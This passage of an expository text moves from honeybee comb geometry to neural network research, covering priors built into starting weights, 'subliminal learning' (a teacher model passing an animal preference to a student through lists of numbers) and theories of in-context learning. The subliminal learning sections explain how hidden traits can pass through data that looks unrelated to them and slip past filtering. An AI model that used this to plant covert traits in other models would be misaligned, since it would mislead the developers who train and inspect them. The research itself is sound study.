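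In another experiment, the researchers pressed dents into both sides of a wax sheet so that the cells would sit directly back to back. In natural comb, the cells on one side are offset by half a cell from those on the other, and each cell ends in a shallow pyramid. The bees gave the aligned cells flat ends instead. The angle between the flat end and the side wall averaged 90.3 degrees, compared with 116.2 in natural cells. The rule predicts this as well, because four cells share the space at each edge of a flat end. It also predicts the pyramid in natural comb. If three cells share the space equally along every edge, the larger angle of each diamond-shaped face has to be about 109.5 degrees. Earlier mathematicians had calculated that almost exactly this angle would use the least wax, and the bees could arrive at it without aiming to save wax.

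The researchers also looked at places where two separately built pieces of comb met. They matched 350 cells near the join in photographs taken before and after another 8 to 12 hours of building. The average variation among a cell's corner angles fell by about half, and the cells became more equal in size. Gallo and colleagues emphasise that the most irregular cells improved most. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cell with an unusually high first measurement, including one caused by measuring error, tends to have a lower second one. That tendency would not lower the average across all the cells.

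These results count strongly against a fixed angle, but less strongly against surface tension. A soap film meets a flat solid wall at 90 degrees, and three films meet at 120, so a liquid would have formed nearly the same angles there before and after the barrier wore away. The flat ends are harder to explain by surface tension, because four thin films that meet along one edge are unstable and rearrange themselves so that only three meet anywhere, although thick, wet films can behave differently. The main evidence against flowing wax is still the temperature and the bees' visible work, since surface tension doesn't demolish small squares or dig through a barrier more than a millimetre thick.

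Researchers also disagree about the initial shape of a cell. Gallo and colleagues, like Karihaloo and Nazzi, hold that it starts roughly round. Oeder and Schwabe argue that bees never build separate round tubes that later become hexagons, because neighbouring cells share a wall from the start. Shima and colleagues cite X-ray studies in which bees seemed to build hexagons directly. The equal-sharing rule could hold either way, since it concerns what happens once cells touch, but the claim that each bee is trying to make a round cell might not hold if cells don't start round.

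No one has shown how an individual bee carries out the rule, either. Gallo and colleagues inferred it from photographs of the comb, not by following individual bees, and a bee in one cell can't see the whole corner. It might press outwards wherever a wall feels too close, with equal angles as a side effect. The rule also explains little about the comb's overall layout. Gallo and colleagues leave open whether bees plan at that scale or whether other local rules are enough, and Gharooni-Fard and colleagues leave the same question open for the choice between merging, tilting and layering.

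## Training experiments that vary starting weights and data

Shima and colleagues could change the wax sheet under their bees, but they could not have one colony build on every pattern from the same starting point, because building a comb changes the colony. Biologists work around this problem by comparing many similar animals, such as mice from one inbred strain, though no two are identical.

Researchers who train neural networks don't have this problem, because they can vary the starting weights and the data separately. They can save a network's starting weights and train the same network from them on different datasets. They can also keep the data and the order of the examples fixed and draw new random starting weights. Either way, they can repeat the run as often as their computing resources allow and see how much the result varies by chance. The researchers who trained networks on the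 chicks' views mainly changed the architecture and the images. Others have changed the starting weights, which are normally random.

### Starting weights that favour certain languages

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, deliberately put information into a network's starting weights to combine the strengths of two kinds of learner. A *Bayesian* learner starts with a *prior*, an explicit probability for every hypothesis, and updates these probabilities with each example. A good prior lets it learn from very few examples, but the calculation becomes unmanageable with large amounts of ordinary text. A neural network can process that much text but needs many more examples to learn.

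McCoy and Griffiths took their prior from a Bayesian learner that Yang and Piantadosi had built for *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" allows AB, ABAB and ABABAB. The prior gives higher probability to languages with simpler rules. McCoy and Griffiths sampled many languages from it. For each one, they made a temporary copy of the network, trained the copy on some strings from the language and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights in the direction that would have helped the copy learn. They wanted a network that could quickly learn any language of this kind without already knowing a particular one.

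They then taught this prior-trained network 56 languages that they had not used to prepare it. An ordinary network with the same architecture and learning rule needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to do equally well. The prior-trained network nearly matched the Bayesian learner and took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, whereas the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days. Only the starting weights differed between the two networks, so the architecture and learning rule don't by themselves make a network need that many examples.

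McCoy and Griffiths then trained both kinds of network on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had spoken to their children, which is too much text for the Bayesian learner. They scored the networks by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 20 means the network's uncertainty about the next word is the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Network and text | Ordinary | Prior-trained | Advantage |
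|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 1/32 of the text | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Large network, half of the text | 23.4 | 22.7 | 0.7 |
| Large network, all of the text | 19.75 | 19.67 | 0.08 |

Starting weights and training text interact. For the large network, doubling the text removed most of the advantage of better starting weights, but large networks trained on very little English also gained hardly anything from them. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a network prepared on languages with at most ten symbols must be trained on a certain amount of English before its starting weights become useful for a vocabulary of 17,000 words.

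Perplexity also doesn't show where the prior training helped. The artificial languages included rules that repeat a unit any number of times, and the prior-trained network usually did better on English sentences with long repeated structures, such as "on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

In Marr's terms, the prior belongs to the computational level, and the network is one procedure that behaves roughly as the prior requires. For the formal languages, one can estimate from the prior roughly how many examples the network will need, without knowing its weights. But the choice of procedure matters, because the same preparation worked less well on transformers than on the older type of network that McCoy and Griffiths mainly used. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the method to learning concepts instead of languages.

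The prior-trained network got its starting weights from earlier training, so which weights count as the starting ones depends on which stage of training we treat as the start. McCoy and Griffiths don't suggest that children get their inborn abilities in the same way.

### Learning a preference from lists of numbers

Developers often train one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from its teacher even when the outputs seem unrelated to that trait. They called this *subliminal learning*.

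*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher gives a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction (a *system prompt*) that tells it, for example, that it loves wolves. The researcher asks the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researcher then trains a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about wolves. Finally, the researcher asks the student to name its favourite animal.

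In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers and the student in 50.4 per cent. Saying that the student "likes" wolves is shorthand for this increase.

Abilities can spread in a similar way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model was trained to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, and then answered unrelated instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. The teacher's accuracy was 95.2 per cent.

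### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this can happen when teacher and student start with the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core. Suppose that training has changed the teacher's weights slightly. The student now takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all. If we measure the student's error by the squared difference between the outputs, then to a good approximation

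overlap = 2 × step size × sum of (change in each of the teacher's outputs)²

The overlap is positive when the student's step points partly in the direction the teacher's weights moved. The overlap is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and the student never steps away from the teacher. If the teacher moved in the direction that most increases its preference for wolves, a positive overlap means the student's preference for wolves will also increase slightly.

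A network with three weights shows why the teacher and student must start with the same weights. The network multiplies an input of 1 by a weight w, then multiplies the result by u to give a "number" output and by v to give an "animal" output. All three weights start at 1, and training changes only w. Training the teacher to give a higher animal output raises its w to 2, so its number output also rises from 1 to 2. A student with the same starting weights is then trained only on the teacher's number output. To match it, the student's w has to rise, which also raises the student's animal output. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises both w and the animal output from 1 to 1.2.

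Now suppose another student starts with u at −1. Its number output is −1, which can rise only if w falls. One step towards the trained teacher lowers w to 0.4. Some of this fall would have happened without the teacher's training, since one step towards the teacher's original output would have lowered w to 0.6. The training therefore reduced this student's animal output by 0.2, whereas it increased the first student's by 0.2.

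*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern for larger networks. When the teacher's and student's starting weights match, the effect of the teacher's training on the student involves the same quantities twice, giving a square, which can't be negative. When the starting weights differ, as in the example, the effect is a product of different quantities and can have either sign.

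The theorem covers only the student's first step, after which the student has new weights and the calculation has to start again. It also assumes that the teacher hasn't moved far from the starting point it shares with the student. When Zhang and Chen increased the size of the teacher's training steps in small networks, students did better at first because the teacher had learned more, but with still larger steps they did worse because the teacher had moved too far.

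Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens after the first step. Their teacher and student were small networks for reading handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to recognise digits, and the student only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified 55 per cent of digits correctly on average, where guessing would give 10. Over 100 repetitions with different random numbers, its accuracy ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

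At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would most improve its digit reading. The two agreed slightly on 78 per cent of the steps. The average agreement was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They then repeated the training but removed the shared part of every step on which the directions agreed. The student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent, so it could not learn to read digits without this slight agreement.

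The theorem gives a condition under which transfer should happen, but doesn't rule out transfer under other conditions. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that they are.

### Separating starting weights from data order

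Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Some versions started from the same random weights but read their training text in a different order, and others differed in both starting weights and order. Tang and colleagues found that the published versions meant to differ only in starting weights had not used different ones, so they trained two new versions.

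Tang and colleagues trained each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with dog, cat, lion or pig. They then trained each student on 10,000 of the teacher's number lists, and a control student on lists that the teacher's original model had written before this training. The gain is the probability that the student assigns to the animal's name minus the probability that its control assigns. They tried many training settings, for a total of about 51,000 runs for these four animals.

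They did the same with a second family, OLMo, using only elephants. The OLMo models differ in their training text, or *corpus*, and not just in its order.

| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia: median gain | Pythia: runs counted | OLMo: median gain | OLMo: runs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data | 35.3 points | 97% | 9.6 points | 86% |
| Starting weights only | 6.0 | 47% | 2.1 | 37% |
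| Data order (Pythia) or corpus (OLMo) only | 1.9 | 16% | 3.4 | 48% |
| Neither | 0.8 | 19% | 2.5 | 37% |

For Pythia, the gain with nothing shared is 0.8 points. Sharing only the starting weights adds 5.2 points, and sharing only the data order adds 1.1. If these effects were additive, sharing both would give a gain of 0.8 + 5.2 + 1.1 = 7.1 points. The actual gain is 35.3, which leaves 28.2 for the interaction. For OLMo, addition predicts 2.5 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.0 points, and the actual gain of 9.6 leaves 6.6 for the interaction. Measuring the gains on a logarithmic scale would not remove the interaction. For Pythia, multiplying the separate effects predicts a gain of about 14 points, less than half the actual gain.

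These medians may mislead because they cover only the runs in which the student beat every control for the same pair of models and the same animal. For Pythia, that includes nearly all the runs in the top row but fewer than a fifth of those in the bottom row. The rows also contain different proportions of each animal. Tang and colleagues report enough detail to check both problems. Calculating the interaction separately for each of the four animals gives values between 21 and 41 points. They also report average differences that include the unsuccessful runs. For dogs, compared with sharing nothing, the average is 45.4 points higher when both the starting weights and the data order are shared, 6.8 points higher when only the starting weights are shared, and 0.3 points lower when only the data order is shared. This gives an interaction of 38.9 points. The same calculation for OLMo gives 8.6.

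The averages also show that sharing the data order has no detectable effect on dogs unless the starting weights match too, and then the effect is large. Changing the scale can't remove this kind of interaction, as with the rats in restricted cages. In OLMo, even sharing the starting weights has no detectable effect unless the corpus is also the same.

This pattern makes more sense given that the theorem's starting weights are those the student has when it begins to learn from the teacher's numbers, after it has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. Two Pythia models that began with the same random weights have different weights by then if they were trained on the text in a different order. Only the top row of the table, where teacher and student come from the same pretrained model, meets the theorem's condition. The student's weights at this stage depend jointly on its original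 weights and its earlier training, so sharing only one of the two with the teacher loses most of the benefit.

The results therefore don't contradict the theorem, but they show that its condition isn't necessary for transfer. Even without shared starting weights or data order, 5,010 Pythia students beat all their controls, whereas chance alone would rarely produce more than 586. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between Pythia models of different sizes, and between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. The median gains among successful runs were 1.9 and 2.5 points. A smaller experiment could easily miss a gain of a point or two in a fifth of the runs, for the reason Wahlsten gave about interactions in animals. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language, so they may not occur in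 normal use.

How much shared weights help also depends on the training data. In another set of experiments, the student wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. In the comparison across Pythia models, every student gained relative to its control, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. One likely reason is that the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, even where no animal appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out 43 animal-name tokens sharply reduced the transfer. Most models can use a fairly direct trace of the trait in the data, but when the data contain only numbers, it helps a great deal if the student and teacher are the same model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that earlier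 work had also found transfer between different models when the teacher answered questions on a broad range of subjects.

Tang and colleagues also separated the two roles. They took copies of Pythia-160M from 13 points in its original training and used each copy as a teacher for every other. The copy from step 85,000 was a better teacher than student. In this and similar grids, the amount of transfer was roughly the product of one number for the teacher and another for the student, with a correction for how close the two copies were in training. This description accounted for about 95 to 98 per cent of the variation. The product is an interaction that would disappear on a logarithmic scale, like the one between fertiliser and crop variety, but the correction would remain.

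### Explanations at different levels

None of this explains how a list of numbers can transmit a liking for dogs. One possibility is that a teacher that likes dogs uses some numbers more often than others. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists. They then made new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, so their order carried no information. Between copies of the same model, these lists preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Earlier researchers, using larger models, had found that shuffling the numbers among a teacher's answers removed most of the transfer. In Woodward's terms, once the frequencies are fixed, the order of the numbers is nearly irrelevant in some Pythia experiments but clearly matters in OLMo.

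The frequencies in the data do not explain why a student that has learned them should start to prefer dogs. The alignment that Kitkana and Arora measured addresses this at the level of single training steps. The effect disappeared when they removed the alignment, which is strong support, but the evidence comes from a small network that recognises digits.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the result of training more coarsely. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*, as the model processes text. They compared a model's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal and took the average difference, which gives a direction. Adding it to the activations can push the model towards the animal without any instruction. Training shifted the student's activations in much the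 same direction.

Removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented almost all of the transfer. In the student, cancelling the shift that training had produced removed more than half of the liking, and adding that shift to an untrained model produced the liking. The direction also helped predict for which of 16 animals the liking would transfer. For four of them, adding the direction had no effect on the original model's answers, and students didn't acquire those likings either.

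These explanations mostly fit together. An instruction shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. When a student with the same weights learns to predict those numbers, each training step pushes its activations a little in that direction, and the accumulated shift changes its answers about animals. Blank and colleagues found some direct evidence for the middle of this process in a language model, where the training signal from a cat-loving teacher's numbers had a small but consistent component along the direction for cats. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) gives this account some independent support. When a student was used as the part of an image generator that reads the text, the generator drew the student's animal more often than before. Much of the change in the system's image representations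 came from a constant shift.

Hadley and Gultepe suggest that the numbers and the animal are connected by an accident of the weights, with no meaning behind it, as if a preference for cats happened to make 087 slightly more likely. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. If the connection depended on something meaningful that the model had learned, noise should weaken the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. An accidental connection would explain why transfer is so much stronger within one model than between models, since another model would have different accidents. It doesn't explain why Tang and colleagues still found small gains between unrelated models.

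The explanations conflict on some points. Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitated a single direction when researchers created the teacher by adding one, but not when they created it with an instruction, the case Blank and colleagues studied. Different measurements may explain part of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe compared their students with a direction obtained by prompting the model to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues used the effect of the instruction itself. The two groups also used different models. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to learn a direction straight from the number lists of an instructed teacher, and that failed too, so a single direction may not be enough to describe every model.

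Other disagreements concern the training method. Most of these researchers used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when the correction was of intermediate complexity, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and none with the simplest training rule, which uses the same step size for every weight. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M with that rule. So neither LoRA nor a more elaborate rule is always necessary, though they may be in the larger models that the other two groups tested.

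The model's behaviour also depends on the present situation. Nief and colleagues' student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, which told the model that its name was Qwen. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9 per cent, not far above the original 8.9. In similar experiments with cats and eagles, they switched the trained correction on only while the model processed the word "Qwen", and recovered most of the effect. A researcher who tested the student only without the prompt might have concluded that it had learned almost nothing from the numbers.

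Among teachers made from the same copy of Pythia, the strength of a teacher's liking for an animal predicts fairly well what its student will learn. But teachers made from early copies named the right animal almost every time, and their students learned little from their numbers. Tang and colleagues also trained teachers on documents that mentioned people's fondness for bears, then trained students on these teachers' next-token probabilities. Putting the mention at the start of each document instead of the end left the teachers about equally fond of bears, but their students picked up much less of that fondness. Writing the mention in the first person made the teachers fonder of bears but their students less fond. Teachers that give the same answers about animals can therefore affect their students differently, depending on how they came to give those answers.

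## Predicting a network from its task and data alone

Tang and colleagues could not tell from a teacher's answers alone what its students would learn. *Rational analysis*, a method that the psychologist John Anderson developed for human behaviour, rests on the more hopeful assumption that we can often predict what a learner will do without looking inside it. The researcher works out the best response to a task, given the learner's goal, surroundings and limits, and predicts that the learner will respond that way. Herbert Simon had considered studying people's environments instead of the people, and thought this would work only if people adapted perfectly. Rational analysis allows for imperfect learners, but the researcher must then specify their limits.

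The method is most likely to work on small artificial tasks, because researchers can calculate the best response exactly and compare it with a network's outputs. Much of this work concerns in-context learning, in which a network learns a task from examples in the prompt.

### Why networks learn from their prompts

In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues looked for features of the training data that produce in-context learning. Transformers acquired it when items tended to recur close together and many items were rare, as in ordinary text. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time, did not acquire it from the same data. The data and the architecture were therefore both necessary for in-context learning.

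In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of tasks. Each task was a hidden list of weights. The prompt gave some inputs with their outputs, which were weighted sums of the inputs plus noise, and the transformer had to predict the output for a new input. Transformers trained on a few tasks did well only on those tasks. Those trained on more than a certain number could also do new tasks, and their answers were much the same as those of ridge regression, a standard statistical method.

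This is odd, because training rewards a network only for accuracy on the training tasks. A network would do best by treating every prompt as an example of one of those tasks, but it would then fail on anything new. Another puzzle is that the ability to handle new tasks can appear during training and later fade, as Aaditya Singh and colleagues found in the same year.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for all of this. Its simplest task uses urns that hold balls of several types in fixed proportions. Before training, a program chooses a set of urns at random. For each training sequence, it picks one of these urns and repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. The network has to predict each ball from the ones before it.

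Two ideal predictors for this task differ only in their prior. The *memorizing predictor* gives equal probability to each urn in the training set and none to any other. The *generalizing predictor* treats every possible mix of balls as equally likely.

Suppose that the balls are red or blue and there are two training urns. Urn A is 80 per cent red and urn B is 20 per cent red. The prompt shows three red balls and one blue. The memorizing predictor first works out how likely each urn was to produce them:

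urn A: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1024

urn B: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0064

Urn A is 16 times as likely, which gives it a probability of 94 per cent. The forecast for red is then 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 76 per cent. The generalizing predictor just counts, after adding one imaginary ball of each colour:

probability of red = (red balls + 1) / (all balls + number of colours) = 4 / 6 = 67 per cent

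If the balls come from one of the two training urns, no forecast can beat the memorizing predictor's. Suppose instead that they come from a new urn that is 60 per cent red, and the prompt shows 60 red balls and 40 blue. The memorizing predictor assigns odds of about a trillion to one that this is urn A, so it forecasts red at 80 per cent. The generalizing predictor's forecast is 61/102, or about 59.8 per cent, which is almost exactly right.

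### Trading accuracy against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues then treat training as a contest between these two predictors. They write the odds in favour of memorizing as

log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × loss gap − complexity gap

N is the number of training steps. The *loss gap* is how much worse the generalizing predictor does, on average, on the training sequences. The *complexity gap* is how much more complicated the memorizing predictor is. When the log odds are zero, the two predictors have equal weight.

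The formula assumes that neural networks make poorer use of their data than an ideal learner would, so the evidence builds up more slowly than the number of steps. The number α sets how much more slowly, and γ sets the overall rate. The formula also assumes that networks tend towards simple solutions. In theory, a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that carries it out, but nobody can compute that length. Wurgaft and colleagues instead compress a file containing the predictor's code and data with four compression programs and take the smallest result. For the memorizing predictor, the file includes a table of all the training urns, so it grows with their number. The formula raises each file size to a power, β, before subtracting, and β sets how heavily complexity counts.

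The network's forecast should then be a mixture:

forecast = p × memorizing forecast + (1 − p) × generalizing forecast

where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds)). To see how this works, take some invented values: γ = 1, α = 0.5, a loss gap of 0.02 and a complexity gap of 4. The log odds are then 0.02 × √N − 4. For the prompt with three red balls and one blue, the forecast changes as follows:

| Training steps | Log odds | Weight on memorizing | Forecast for red |
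|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −2 | 12% | 68% |
| 40,000 | 0 | 50% | 72% |
| 90,000 | 2 | 88% | 75% |
| 160,000 | 4 | 98% | 76% |

Early in training there is little evidence, so the simpler predictor has most of the weight and the network can handle new urns. Later the memorizing predictor's accuracy on the training urns outweighs its complexity, and the network gradually loses this ability. This would explain Singh's result. It would also explain the effect Raventós found, because a longer list of tasks is more complex to store, which delays the switch.

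We can find the time of the switch by setting the log odds to zero:

steps until the switch = (complexity gap / (γ × loss gap))^(1/(1−α))

With α at 0.5 the exponent is 2, so doubling the complexity gap makes the switch take four times as long. Adding urns also tends to shrink the loss gap, because a memorizing predictor that has stored thousands of urns gives much the same forecasts as one that allows for every possible urn. If the loss gap halved as well, the switch would take sixteen times as long.

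### How well the formula predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on small transformers with three kinds of task: the urns, a version of Raventós's regression task, and a task in which the network labels an item after seeing labelled examples. They used 72 combinations of kind of task, network width, prompt length and number of dimensions (for urns, the number of ball types). For each combination, they trained 11 networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps. They compared the formula's predictions with the networks' outputs at many points in training.

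For each combination, they chose α, β and γ to fit the outputs at 80 per cent of the points and kept the other 20 per cent as a check. In the regression task, the formula accounted for an average of 97 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs. For the urns, the average rank correlation between forecasts and outputs was 0.97, and in the labelling task the average agreement was 0.92. They also measured where the outputs lay between the two predictors, on a scale from 0 (generalizing) to 1 (memorizing). This position correlated with p at 0.98 or 0.99, although they had not fitted p to it.

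The formula uses only three numbers. An earlier method, by Park and colleagues, also mixes predictors but chooses the mixture separately for every number of tasks and every point in training. Covering many of these combinations would take more than 900 numbers, and the method could not forecast a point it had not been fitted to. Removing any of the formula's three numbers made it clearly worse. Without α, for example, it predicted memorization much too early.

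Wurgaft and colleagues report that the formula also did well on the points they had set aside, though their average scores combine these with the fitted points. The points came from the same grid, so this check is easier than forecasting a new kind of network. A harder test was to forecast when networks trained on more urns would switch to memorizing. Switching took up to 10 million training steps for 512 urns. The time rose faster than the number of urns, as the formula predicts, but the last two switches departed from the predicted curve because the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than expected.

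They also challenge Raventós and colleagues' claim that, above the threshold number of tasks, a network only becomes more like the generalizing predictor as it trains. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both predictors, but the memorizing one faster. The threshold might therefore partly depend on when the researchers stopped training.

The formula covers only prompts from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues have not yet extended it to prompts from new tasks. It also leaves out the start of training. At step zero it would give nearly all the weight to the generalizing predictor, as if an untrained network could already do the task. They therefore apply it only once a mixture of the two predictors describes the network's outputs well, a point they find by examining those outputs. Some networks also settle before they have memorized fully,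 which the formula does not predict. Gradually reducing the step size brought some of them closer to the formula's predictions, but this was sensitive to small changes in training, such as the length of the warm-up period.

The measure of complexity failed in three of the labelling conditions. When there were only a few items to remember, the networks memorized them, but the compressed files for the two predictors were about the same size, so the formula did not favour memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in those conditions. The failure suggests that short code is not always easy for a transformer to learn.

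### What the three fitted numbers contribute

Within its range, this is good evidence that one level of description can suffice. Once we know the tasks, the number of steps and the three fitted numbers, we would learn little more from the weights about a network's outputs on its training tasks. The description does not mention circuits or individual connections.

The formula's inputs still have two causal sources. The training tasks come from the environment, while α, β and γ mostly stand for the network's endowment, meaning how slowly it learns from evidence and how strongly it favours simplicity. When Wurgaft and colleagues used wider networks, which have more weights, they found more memorization, and the formula matched this only with a smaller β. The number of tasks at which a network changes from memorizing to generalizing therefore depends on its width, so task and architecture interact.

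Wurgaft and colleagues found β by fitting outputs separately for each combination, and nobody derived it from the design of a transformer, either. β fell regularly as width increased, so one might guess its value for an untried width, but for an untried architecture someone would have to train some networks first. The predictions therefore need more than the task and data, though they don't require reading the weights.

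Accurate forecasts also don't show whether a network is weighing two hypotheses. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) makes the general point that good average accuracy does not show that a network uses Bayesian inference. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) gets the same rise and fall of generalization from a different account, without fitting any curves to training runs. It studies *kernel machines*, which compare a new prompt with the training prompts using a fixed measure of similarity. A kernel machine can't develop circuits, but it learns the simpler parts of a pattern before the more complicated ones.

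In the regression task, a kernel machine first learns the average of all the training tasks. It then learns to adjust this average to fit the examples in the prompt, which is roughly what the generalizing predictor does. With much more data it learns finer details, which pull its answer towards the nearest training task. On this account, the generalizing solution is a partly learned version of the memorizing one, so the two are not separate, competing hypotheses.

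The two accounts suggest different experiments. Turnbull and Simon argue that what matters is how closely the training tasks resemble a *Gaussian* distribution (a smooth, bell-shaped cloud), not how many there are. A small set of tasks forms separate clumps, and a network that learns where the clumps are is memorizing. When Turnbull and Simon removed these finer regularities without changing the number of tasks, transformers began to memorize substantially later. In Woodward's terms, the arrangement of the tasks is not conditionally irrelevant given their number. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula might capture part of this effect, since they calculate the loss gap from the actual tasks, but the number of tasks alone is too coarse a variable.

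Some questions may need facts about the network's parts. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on *Markov chains*, sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. They describe two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below the lower threshold, the networks memorize without first learning the best general method. Between the thresholds, the networks learn that method and later lose it. Above the upper threshold, they seem to keep it however long training lasts.

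Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold by a race between two circuits that form at different speeds, and the upper one by a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, by contrast, enough training always leads to memorization as long as memorizing is more accurate. No one can train a network forever, so the evidence for a permanent limit is indirect. Gibson and colleagues infer it from how quickly the generalizing period lengthens as the number of chains rises. If they are right, predictions for very long training would need to include the network's capacity, which might be just one more fitted number but would be hard to guess from the task.

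### Simplicity within a single prompt

A preference for simple explanations can also appear when a trained network responds to a prompt. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a mixture of Markov chains. In some chains the next symbol depended on the last one, and in others on the last three. A rule that uses three symbols can give the same predictions as a rule that uses one, by ignoring the other two. But when the prompt came from a one-symbol chain, the transformers relied on counts of which symbol followed the last one, not on longer patterns.

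Bayesian inference produces this preference without a separate penalty for complexity. Suppose we have a first ball and eight further draws. Red was followed by red twice and by blue twice, and blue was also followed by red twice and by blue twice. The simple hypothesis is that there is one urn with an unknown mix. The flexible one is that there are two such urns, one for draws after a red ball and one for draws after a blue ball. If every mix is equally likely in advance, the probabilities of this exact sequence of eight draws are

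one urn: 4! × 4! / 9! = 1/630

two urns: (2! × 2! / 5!)² = 1/900

The flexible hypothesis can also match this sequence, but it spreads its probability over many sequences in which the last colour matters. The simple hypothesis therefore leads by 1.4 to 1, and its lead would usually grow if more balls showed the same lack of pattern.

Deora and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-4, a large language model. They gave it strings of binary digits, each with an answer that matched both the first digit and the majority of the second, fourth and fifth. On new strings where the two rules disagreed, GPT-4 consistently copied the first digit. This is only one type of puzzle, and GPT-4 was trained on so much text that we can't tell whether it favoured the rule because it was simple or because it was familiar.

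### Embers of autoregression

Nobody can write down the ideal predictor for ordinary text the way Wurgaft and colleagues did for urns. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) notes that we don't know the correct inference for natural language, so we can't distinguish Bayesian calculation from learned shortcuts. Researchers can still use the training task to predict which mistakes a model is likely to make.

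In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Griffiths and three colleagues predicted how language models would behave from three facts. The models are neural networks, and so sensitive to statistics; they learn by autoregression, which means predicting the next word from the ones before it; and most of their training text comes from the internet. The researchers predicted that models would do better when the right answer was a common piece of text, even on tasks where its frequency should make no difference. They expected the wording of the question to have a similar but smaller effect.

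GPT-4 behaved as they expected, according to results given by Ku and colleagues. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent if the answer was 29, probably because people write 30 more often. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when the message was an unlikely string of words.

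A Bayesian calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the evidence in the list favours 29 over 30 by two to one, but 30 is five times as common in text. Combining the two gives odds of five to two for 30, the wrong answer. If the evidence favoured 29 by a thousand to one, the difference in frequency would hardly matter. The effect should therefore be largest when a model extracts only weak evidence from the list, and shrink as models get better at the task.

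OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, allowed a partial test. OpenAI had used rewards to train it to solve problems by first writing out a chain of reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on a preview version of o1. The preview did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely.

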